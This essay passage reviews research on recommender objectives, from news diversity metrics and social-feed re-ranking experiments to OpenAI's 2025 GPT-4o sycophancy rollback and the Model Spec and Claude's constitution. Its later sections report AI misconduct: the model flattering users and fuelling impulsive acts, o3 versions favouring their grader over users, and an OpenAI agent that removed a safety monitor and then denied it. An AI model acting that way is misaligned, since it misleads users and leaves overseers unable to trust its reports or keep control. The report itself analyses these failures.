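Most of this work has stayed in research. The original RADio code was slow and hard to reuse, according to the description of *RADio-* (2024), a simplified version. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) adapts RADio's metrics to the ways articles frame an issue, and *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) adapts them to the candidate stage, leaving out the rank weights. Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe RADio as a way to evaluate recommendations and say that using it to produce them needs more theoretical work. Most methods for diversifying a list compare individual items, whereas RADio can score only the list as a whole.

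In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building...*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe what happened when academics tried to apply news recommendation research to a real service. Since January 2025, their platform, POPROX, has sent subscribers a personalised daily newsletter of Associated Press articles. Other researchers can run experiments on the platform.

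The team found a usable ranking model, NRMS, and trained it on the MSN News data. NRMS was one of four neural recommenders in the RADio test, where its recommendations were closest to the topics readers had chosen before. That suits the liberal model of democracy, although the team chose NRMS for practical reasons. NRMS takes only headlines as input, so it could not use most of the Associated Press's article labels. Many other published models learn a separate representation for each article, which does not help with new stories.

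The team also found little research to help with other basic features. Subscribers wanted to say which topics interested them, but the team found no research on news recommenders that used this information. It also found few directly relevant methods for combining "Top News" chosen by editors with a personalised section, although commercial news services commonly do this. Published methods for improving diversity and fairness and reducing bias were difficult to combine because they often reorder the same list or have conflicting goals. For instance, a re-ranker that equalises party mentions might undo the changes made by one that matches a reader's favourite topics.

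Higley and colleagues mention attempts to quantify news diversity but do not report using RADio or commonality in the newsletter. They still rely largely on "taste-testing", their term for reading the recommendations and judging whether they seem right. POPROX could still provide evidence that stored data can't. Researchers could send one group a newsletter with equal space for opposing views and another the usual version, then ask both to explain the arguments of a party they dislike. They would have to persuade people to answer, because very few subscribers have completed the platform's short weekly surveys.

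## Experiments that re-rank social media feeds

In 2018 Facebook announced in a post called "Bringing People Closer Together" that its news feed would favour what it called meaningful social interactions. It did this by giving more weight to "deeper" kinds of engagement, such as comments and emoji reactions, which include a heart and an angry face.

Comments are a plausible but imperfect proxy for closeness, because people comment on their friends' wedding photos but also comment to argue. Suppose a like earns 1 point and a comment earns 10 (these weights are invented). A photo of a friend's baby with 40 likes and 5 comments would score 90, while a post insulting another party's voters, with 10 likes and 30 furious comments, would score 310.

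In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that posts about the political out-group, the side the author opposes, were particularly effective at attracting comments and reactions. The most popular reaction across their data was "angry". They suggested that Facebook's change may have helped promote hostile posts, but they could not confirm this because they observed how people responded to posts, not how Facebook ranked them. Facebook had chosen both the aim and the proxy, and outsiders could not try a different proxy on the same feed.

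### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers now use browser extensions to experiment on social media feeds without the platforms' cooperation. When a volunteer opens a social media site on a computer, the extension intercepts the posts before they appear and sends them to the researchers' server. The server can reorder, remove or add posts, and the volunteer sees the altered feed. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to the method.

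Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content...*, used an extension only to collect tweets. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each.

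The tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, which is enough to move from the 50th percentile to roughly the 59th. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. After reading these tweets, users felt worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side.

Users also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the engagement ranking's tweets to those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the service with the engagement ranking, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

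Milli and colleagues used these answers to simulate a new feed. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and the feed showed the ten highest-scoring tweets. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

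When several tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues broke the tie in favour of those without hostility instead of at random. This small change to the rule greatly reduced hostile content without giving users more tweets from their own side. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of tweets might find more from the other side that users would welcome. Nobody used the simulated feed, so how much it would reduce engagement is unknown.

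### Moving hostile posts down

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) based a ranking objective on an aim for society instead of users' preferences. They built it from measures that social scientists use for anti-democratic attitudes. The method worked on a fixed feed in a laboratory setting, and several of the same researchers then tried it on people's own X feeds.

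That experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, studied affective polarisation, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for supporters of another. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the software worked. A language model identified the political posts in a feed and checked each for eight attitudes, including partisan hostility, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. About one post in ten expressed at least four of the eight and so counted as polarising.

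The team ran two experiments in the summer of 2024, each with its own control group, and 1,256 people completed them. In one, after three days with an ordinary feed, some participants spent a week with the polarising posts moved far down their feeds, which cut the number they saw by 91 per cent. In the other, the software added such posts, and exposure to them rose by 23 per cent.

Participants rated the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The effect reversed when the treatment did, which is good evidence that the posts caused it. Its size is much less certain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the warming effect ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so it could be close to zero. People also felt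 less angry and sad while using the feed with fewer polarising posts, but this difference had gone by the final survey.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change with about three years of rising hostility in American society. The comparison helps readers judge the size of the change, but a survey taken the day after a week-long treatment can't show how long the warmth lasted.

The 2024 paper reports no statistically significant effect on engagement. People shown fewer polarising posts liked 4.15 per cent of posts, against 4.96 per cent in the control group, and reposted 0.46 per cent, against 0.74. The experiment was too small to distinguish these differences, of 16 and 38 per cent, from chance, so a company would be unwise to read the result as proof that the change does not reduce engagement.

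Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election tested blunter changes, such as chronological feeds and fewer posts from like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues think their approach worked because it directly targeted polarising content. A chronological feed stops the algorithm from promoting angry posts but still includes every angry post from the accounts a person follows.

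### Five rankers on three platforms

The largest independent test so far came from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition for new ranking algorithms. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested three of the entries and two simpler rankers of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a US presidential election. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking.

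| Ranker | Users | What it did to the feed | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | Did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Lower, not significant |
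| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both sides to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | 1,444 | Inserted news from 95 credible sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues note that this is similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment. However, Piccardi's team measured only warmth towards the other party, and part of the 1.5-degree narrowing came from participants cooling towards their own party.

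The result is also fragile because the team tested ten main outcomes, which it had registered in advance. Polarisation passed the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, but if no ranker had any effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one such result 40 per cent of the time. All five estimates pointed the same way, which is some reassurance, but the five groups shared a single control group. If that group had happened to become more hostile, all five rankers would have looked effective. The agreement with the earlier experiment on X is probably the best reason to believe the effect. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, an entry in a library of design ideas, rates the evidence for promoting civil posts as only "Emergent".

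The measurements partly support the claim in the paper's subtitle that polarisation can be reduced "without Sacrificing Engagement". Users spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Diverse Approval was the exception on X, where it reduced the time people spent. The increase on X suggests that the existing algorithm was not the best one for keeping people there, though Facebook and Reddit would still have to accept a small loss of engagement.

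In a survey about their recent time on the platforms, people with altered feeds also reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 standard deviations). Add News had the largest effect on polarisation and the worst effect on experience, at −0.068. Stray and colleagues don't know why. The reason may be that news is often unpleasant, or that the inserted posts displaced something people wanted to see.

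Of the rankers, Add News was closest to a public broadcaster's idea of public value, and its designers meant it to make people better informed. The team tested participants' knowledge of the news, which broadcasters' surveys usually don't do, and found no significant improvement.

### Ranking by a user's own values

All these objectives concerned politics, which makes up only part of most feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let users choose from 19 broader values. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and tolerance, tend to go together, while opposite values, such as caring and power, conflict.

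The system ranks a feed in four steps:

1. A language model reads a post, including its images and links, and scores how strongly it expresses each of the 19 values, from 0 to 6.
2. The user gives each value a weight from −1 ("show me less") to 1 ("show me more") by moving a slider.
3. The program multiplies each of the post's scores by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by their totals and settles ties by keeping the platform's order.

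In an invented example, Ana gives caring a weight of 1, achievement −0.5 and tradition 0.25. Ben gives caring 0, achievement 1 and tradition −0.5.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Tradition | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague wins an award | 1 | 5 | 0 | −1.5 | 5 |
| Neighbours repair a flooded house | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 1 |
| A village holds its annual festival | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3.5 | −3 |

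Ana sees the flooded house first and the award last. Ben sees the award first and the festival last.

On the scoring scale, a post gets 0 for a value if it either has nothing to do with that value or attacks it. A post mocking the village festival would score 0 for tradition, the same as a post about the weather. Someone who cares about tradition can therefore use the slider to find posts that support it, but not to avoid posts that mock it.

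Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked the language model's scores on 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on a six-point scale, slightly less than the 1.07 points for an individual person's. An error of about a point is still enough to change the order of many posts.

The main test was whether people could recognise the effect of the re-ranking. In the first study, 141 X users filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. Asked which version contained more of that value, they were right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were right 89.7 per cent of the time for caring, but did no better than chance for avoiding upsetting others (47.1 per cent).

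In the second study, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider picked out their own feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who changed more than one. If people either recognise their feed or guess, they recognised it in about 45 and 23 per cent of trials respectively. The program applied the formula correctly to the multi-slider feeds, but most people could not have told whether it had. Users' impressions would therefore be a weak check on a platform that offered such sliders but ignored them.

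The feeds that people built were very different from X's. Among those free to move all 19 sliders, the order of posts had almost no correlation with the engagement order (0.06, where 1 would be identical). X's ranking favoured pleasure and novelty, while the users' settings gave the biggest boost to content about the welfare of others. However, the experiment lasted only a single session. People may set the sliders for the person they would like to be and then find the feed dull within days, and only a longer trial could measure that effect.

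Other research with Schwartz's values suggests that the mismatch on X was considerable. IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on a study of 715 American users, says that X's algorithm tended to show people posts that conflicted with their values. These posts made them angry enough to reply, and the algorithm learned from the replies. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the effect was stronger for Democrats. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the company had since cut such recommendations to about a tenth, but outsiders would have to repeat the study to check his claim.

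### Instructions in plain language

Sliders limit users to values that someone else has listed. CTRL-Rec, a system by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, accepts a request in ordinary words, such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". It adds a term to the usual engagement score:

score = engagement score + w × fit between the item and the request

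w sets how much the new aim counts, like λ in a public value formula. A language model would be far too slow to judge every item against every request, so the designers had one judge a large sample, then trained a smaller model to predict its judgements. Because the smaller model is fast enough to search a whole catalogue, CTRL-Rec can find items that the engagement model would never have suggested, which re-ranking a finished list cannot do.

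CTRL-Rec was tested on film recommendations rather than a social feed. Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film review site, spent eight minutes with CTRL-Rec and eight minutes with ordinary filters for genre and decade. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the recommendations at 5.4 with CTRL-Rec and 4.4 without it, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. They marked 16 per cent of suggestions as interesting with CTRL-Rec and 14 per cent with filters alone, but the difference was not significant. Marking films as interesting during a short paid session is also weak evidence of long-term engagement, such as whether people would keep coming back for months.

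Designers can write the instructions too. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave three language models recorded YouTube viewing histories and the 30 videos that YouTube recommended next. In one prompt, they asked only for a ranking that suited the viewer. In the other, they also asked the model to broaden the range of topics and political views and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down. The table gives the results for right-leaning viewing histories, which made up most of the partisan data. Each figure is the probability that a video of the kind described ranks above a video of any other kind, so a random ranking would give 0.5.

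| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Plain prompt | Prompt with social aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.24 to 0.43 |
| On the viewer's main topics | 0.51 | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Closest to what the viewer watched next | 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.55 |

With the plain prompt, two of the three models promoted extreme videos to people who had watched such videos before, although the prompt did not ask for this. The social prompt reversed this but lost most of the gain in relevance. It still matched or slightly beat YouTube's order on both measures of relevance, a modest result because YouTube does not aim for either. It also did not clearly widen the range of political views compared with YouTube's order.

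No viewers saw these rankings, so the study does not measure whether they would reduce engagement. The label "conspiratorial or extreme" is also unreliable. Two human judges agreed on it only moderately, and after a third person settled their disagreements, 38 per cent of the videos the software had flagged did not deserve it. A platform that used the same classifier would demote many legitimate political videos.

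A plain-language instruction is much easier for an outsider to read than a set of weights, but its effect can vary with the model that applies it. Under the same social prompt, extreme videos had a 0.43 chance of ranking above others on one model and 0.24 on another. An auditor who had read the prompt would still have to test the ranking, and retest it whenever the company changed the model.

### Users, surveys and designers

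Of these experiments, Milli's simulated feed, the value sliders and CTRL-Rec take their objectives from what people say they want. This respects users' choices and gives an auditor something definite to compare the feed with. But each user states only their own preferences, which may leave out the interests of other people. Nobody in Milli's study asked for fewer insults against the other party, although the people insulted might have.

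Designers can aim at benefits to society that no user would request, as Facebook did in 2018 and Jia and colleagues did with anti-democratic attitudes. They can also be wrong. Facebook had a reasonable aim but mistakenly assumed that comments measured it.

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, moving up compassionate posts had no significant effect by itself, even though it seems like it should work. Surveying outcomes can expose this kind of mistake, which is why the challenge is more convincing than any argument about which posts ought to calm people down. However, surveys are poor objectives for day-to-day ranking because a platform can't wait three months for questionnaires before it orders a page. It needs a proxy that it can calculate immediately, and surveys to check whether the proxy still works.

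Someone must also decide which outcomes to prioritise. The experiment found that Add News slightly reduced polarisation but made users' experiences less pleasant. Whether a platform would adopt it depends on how the platform weighs those two effects, which the experiment could not determine.

### The paternalism objection

Many people would object to a company or a group of academics deciding how they should feel about their political opponents. Participants in these experiments agreed to take part, but if a platform adopted the same ranking, its users might never know. The aim is also debatable. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little connection between affective polarisation and support for political violence or undemocratic behaviour. Hostility can also be deserved. If a party has tried to overturn an election, its supporters should perhaps become cooler towards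 it, and its opponents have reason to be angry.

Jia replies, in an article by Northeastern University, that "we didn't remove anything" from people's feeds, a decision the team made out of concern about censorship. This is true but makes little difference, because people saw 91 per cent fewer of the posts, even though they could still reach them by scrolling far enough. The reply doesn't apply to Challenging Stereotypes and Diverse Approval, which replaced political posts with others.

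One defence of re-ranking feeds is that no feed is neutral. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that engagement ranking already favours some values over others, and users didn't vote for those values. If X's users would rather not see many of the political tweets it selects, a different ranking may interfere with them less. This argument shows only that there is no special reason to keep the present feed, not that researchers have the authority to choose its replacement.

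Letting people choose their feed answers more of the objection. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes MySky, an optional feed on the social network Bluesky that gives weight to constructive posts. Its users can see what it is for and leave when they like, and more than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026. MySky can count strong disagreement and even anger as constructive if they help people deal with a difference. But the people who sign up for a constructive feed are probably not the ones who most need it. Choice may also produce the one-sided feeds that Milli's simulation predicted. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far any user can mute a value, which would reduce that risk but would bring back a little paternalism.

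Individual choice isn't enough for aims that concern everyone, because one person's hostility affects other people. Ekstrand and colleagues propose that the people affected set such aims together. They want users to be equal partners of the designers, following a Scandinavian tradition in which trade unions gave workers a say in the technology they had to use. The competition behind the Prosocial Ranking Challenge relied slightly less on a single team's judgement, but academics still picked the winners. A panel of ordinary users from both political parties could have chosen the outcomes and decided in advance how much worse an experience they would accept in exchange for less polarisation.

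### What a browser extension can't show

The people in these trials were unusual in that they were willing to install software that reads their feeds and used social media on a computer, while most people mainly use a phone. Many still dropped out. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. People left the groups at similar rates, so the comparison between rankers is fair, but it is harder to say whether the results apply to people unwilling to use the software.

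The final surveys also came during the treatment or the day after it ended. They can't show whether any change lasts, or whether a shift of a few degrees on a feeling thermometer affects how people vote or treat their neighbours.

An extension changes only its user's feed. Stray and colleagues expect a change to the whole platform to have a larger effect, because calmer users would share calmer posts and people who post for an audience would learn that constructive posts reach more people. Clementson (2026) argues more generally, in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, that ranking teaches people what to post and so gradually changes what everyone can read. An A/B test of individual users can't detect this effect, because the treated and untreated groups read posts from the same authors.

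People who post could also learn to please the classifier, as reporters at Swedish Radio might have learned to add background sound to earn a better rating. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team had planned to promote posts that showed nuance, but removed that measure after discovering that its software was mostly detecting long comments. Keeping the measure would have encouraged people to write longer comments, whether or not they were more nuanced.

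## When an assistant was trained on user approval

The researchers who re-ranked social media feeds mostly worked with existing posts. An AI assistant writes its own answers, so rewarding it for pleasing users may teach it to write whatever pleases them. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI trained an update to its GPT-4o model partly on users' ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

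OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, acknowledged that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

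### How thumbs-up ratings entered the reward

OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on examples of good answers. It then rewards the model for high-scoring answers, a stage called reinforcement learning. The scores combine several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

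The company did not give the weights, but an invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. A user plans to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. One possible answer points out that the budget leaves out the rent, and another calls the plan inspiring. Suppose that

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × approval

where w is the share of the reward that depends on users' approval.

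| Answer | Primary score | Approval | Reward at w = 0.2 | Reward at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the missing rent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Calls the plan inspiring | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds one third. If two changes each add 0.2 to w, the candid answer will still win when either change is tested alone, but the flattering answer will win when both are made. Training repeats such comparisons over many answers, so even a small advantage can produce a habit.

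### The warning that OpenAI overruled

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users rather than ordinary requests, such as a question about a restaurant. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance.

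Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks" internally. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and its figures, and it launched the update because the test users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

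The A/B test was much weaker evidence for releasing the update than it looked. OpenAI judged these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and it had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups. Such a model will probably earn them in a test too, whether or not its answers have improved. Only the staff testers judged the model by something other than users' reactions, and they had no minimum score to enforce. At the BBC, a recommender had to reach a set score from editors before release. OpenAI's decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now, because somebody probably feels uneasy about most updates, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little.

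OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

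The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. These changes give staff with a vague but well-founded worry a better chance of stopping a release. The company also planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should filter out some answers that please people only briefly, but satisfaction is still a form of approval. For example, a man whose assistant has convinced him that his brother was entirely to blame for a quarrel may be satisfied with that advice for years.

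### Approval as a proxy

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit raters' quirks so that its answers look better without being better. A thumbs-up expresses a judgement, unlike a click, but users give it straight away, before, for example, the restaurant they asked about has opened or failed. They often asked because they didn't know the answer, and they can't mark it down for an omission they haven't noticed. Ratings, like the comments Facebook gave extra weight, are a reasonable sign of value until a system starts to maximise them.

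Experiments have since measured the gap between the answers people rate highly and the answers that serve them well. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who used a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers as higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A reward based on their ratings would have favoured the sycophantic model.

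Repairing a relationship is not always the right choice, and the experiments measured only what people said they would do. But participants were assigned to models at random, so the two groups should have been about equally at fault in their conflicts. The difference in how right they felt therefore came from the model.

Rathje, who led the earlier study of posts about political opponents, and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with their political views to ones that challenged them. Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. Participants also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, which is a reason to worry about measuring impartiality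 by asking the audience, as Ofcom does for BBC news.

Replacing thumbs-ups with a better metric may not be enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026) reports that later versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single reinforcement learning run sided more with what they had been taught their grader wanted when users or developers wanted something else. If a developer used a public value score as the reward, a model might likewise learn to please whoever awards the score. An auditor would therefore need at least one measure of value that the developer has never used in training.

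### Return visits, subscriptions and advertisements

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It said that spending less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

In the same statement, OpenAI said it looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. But return visits are a kind of engagement, and usage figures don't show whether a student comes back every day because the explanations are good or because they can no longer start an essay alone. Whether people had done what they came for would have been a better test, but OpenAI did not explain how it would measure that.

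It also argued that its interests matched its users', because people whom ChatGPT genuinely helped would stay subscribed. This is plausible for a programmer who can see whether the code runs, but less convincing for personal advice, since the participants in Cheng's experiments were more willing to return to the model that served them worse.

The subscription argument weakened further when OpenAI turned to advertising. In January 2026 it announced that it would test advertisements in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, a low-cost subscription. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommended. It also repeated that it did not optimise for time spent. In February Anthropic responded by promising to keep its rival assistant, Claude, free of advertising.

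An outsider could check part of OpenAI's promise by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and comparing the answers. It would be harder to find out whether advertising affects what the company tries to increase. Each extra conversation is another chance to show an advertisement, so OpenAI can gain from longer use even if no advertiser influences an answer. To rule out an effect on the company's goals, an auditor would have to see which metrics its managers consult when they choose between two versions of a model.

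### Rules or character

Developers can also write down how an assistant should behave, so that users' ratings do not determine this by default. OpenAI's public Model Spec was such a document, and in April 2025 it already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, so the rule did not stop the launch.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* prohibited the model from pursuing revenue or sales for OpenAI as a goal. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan. A good answer compares the plans and suggests that the free one may be enough. Other examples dealt with dependence. If a user feels lonely, the model should offer to talk but not say that talking to them makes it happy. If a user wonders whether to end a relationship, the model should help them think without deciding for them.

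In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Users can still ask the model to argue for one side, but it should not adopt a view merely because they seem to want to hear it.

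*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version of the Spec that also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should consider how the user might feel with more information or more time to think. For instance, it might point out that the user could regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of how the user would feel as a decision the user has already made.

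Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The two companies' documents overlap a good deal on the subjects relevant here.

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The model must not pursue revenue for OpenAI (2025 version) | Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about you is |
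| Dependence | The model should not escalate emotional closeness (2025 version) and should strengthen people's ability to act for themselves (2026 version) | Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and Claude should care whether a person who leans on it has other support |
| Longer-term interests | The model can raise consequences the user may regret, then leave the choice to them (2026 version) | Claude should weigh people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic |

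Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. He regrets that OpenAI removed its instructions to love humanity and be curious along with its guidance on style.

Rules are easier to audit than a general aim such as behaving like a trusted person. A tester can ask a hundred times about upgrading and count how often the model recommends the paid plan to someone who doesn't need it. But rules can miss behaviour that their writers did not foresee. An assistant could end every answer with a tempting offer to continue, which could keep people talking for another half hour without any selling or flirting. A model that had learned the purpose behind the constitution might avoid this without a specific rule.

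Both companies appeal to what users would want on reflection. This is a better aim than immediate approval, but feedback buttons don't measure it. A researcher could approximate it by showing people their own conversations a month later, telling them about anything the assistant had left out, and asking whether they would have preferred a different answer. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, users judged each tweet just after reading it, so even their stated preferences were first reactions.

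The rule about revenue covers only OpenAI and other makers of language models. A shop can build its own assistant on an OpenAI model and tell it to steer customers towards the shop's products, and the 2025 version includes an example in which this is proper behaviour. Anthropic also lets businesses restrict what Claude discusses, but they may not have it manipulate users against the users' own interests, for instance by inventing urgency. OpenAI's principles rule out manipulation too, but a shop's assistant can avoid manipulating anyone and still not mention that another shop sells a cheaper product.

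### From the document to the model

OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people to read, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Its staff use it as a shared reference when they train and evaluate models, and they consider compliance with it, among other things, when they design reward signals. They have no single method for teaching it to models. One technique, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about the written rules before it answers. By the October revision, the company was also exploring new ways to teach the five values.

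Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training. Claude uses it to generate some of the training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. This lets a long document influence far more examples than people could write, but if Claude misreads a passage, its successor may learn the same misreading from the rankings.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Its reasons include that training can lag behind the text, can never cover every situation, and can teach a model to give the right answers for the wrong reasons. A week before the October revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

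In March 2026 OpenAI released the Model Spec Evals, a public test designed to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of example scenarios. Newer models complied more often than older ones. OpenAI attributed a small part of the difference to measuring the older models against rules written after their release, and the rest to real improvement.

Outsiders can at least see what the company considers compliance, which they cannot do with a private reward model. But a few scenarios per rule will miss many faults. If a model breaks a rule one time in ten and the test contains five independent scenarios for it, the model will pass all five 59 per cent of the time. Short scenarios are also unlikely to reveal dependence, which may take months to develop. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October version have obvious answers and so do not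 teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A test built from them would also fail to show how a model handles such cases.

The Model Spec also describes only the model, not the whole product. OpenAI adds memory, break reminders and advertisements around the model, so the model could pass every scenario even if the company redesigned ChatGPT to bring people back more often.

Anthropic's open-source tool Petri uses one AI model to play the user over several turns and another to score the conversation for faults such as sycophancy. Anyone can run it on models from different companies. It tests for general kinds of bad behaviour but does not check a model against each passage of the constitution.

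### Who judges wellbeing

Researchers outside the large companies have also built tests. *HumanAgencyBench*, published in 2025, scores assistants on six habits that support people's control over their lives, such as encouraging them to learn and leaving important decisions to them. Language models write the test questions and grade the answers. The assistants tested showed low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on not trying to change users' values, so a buyer who looked only at the average would miss their main weakness.

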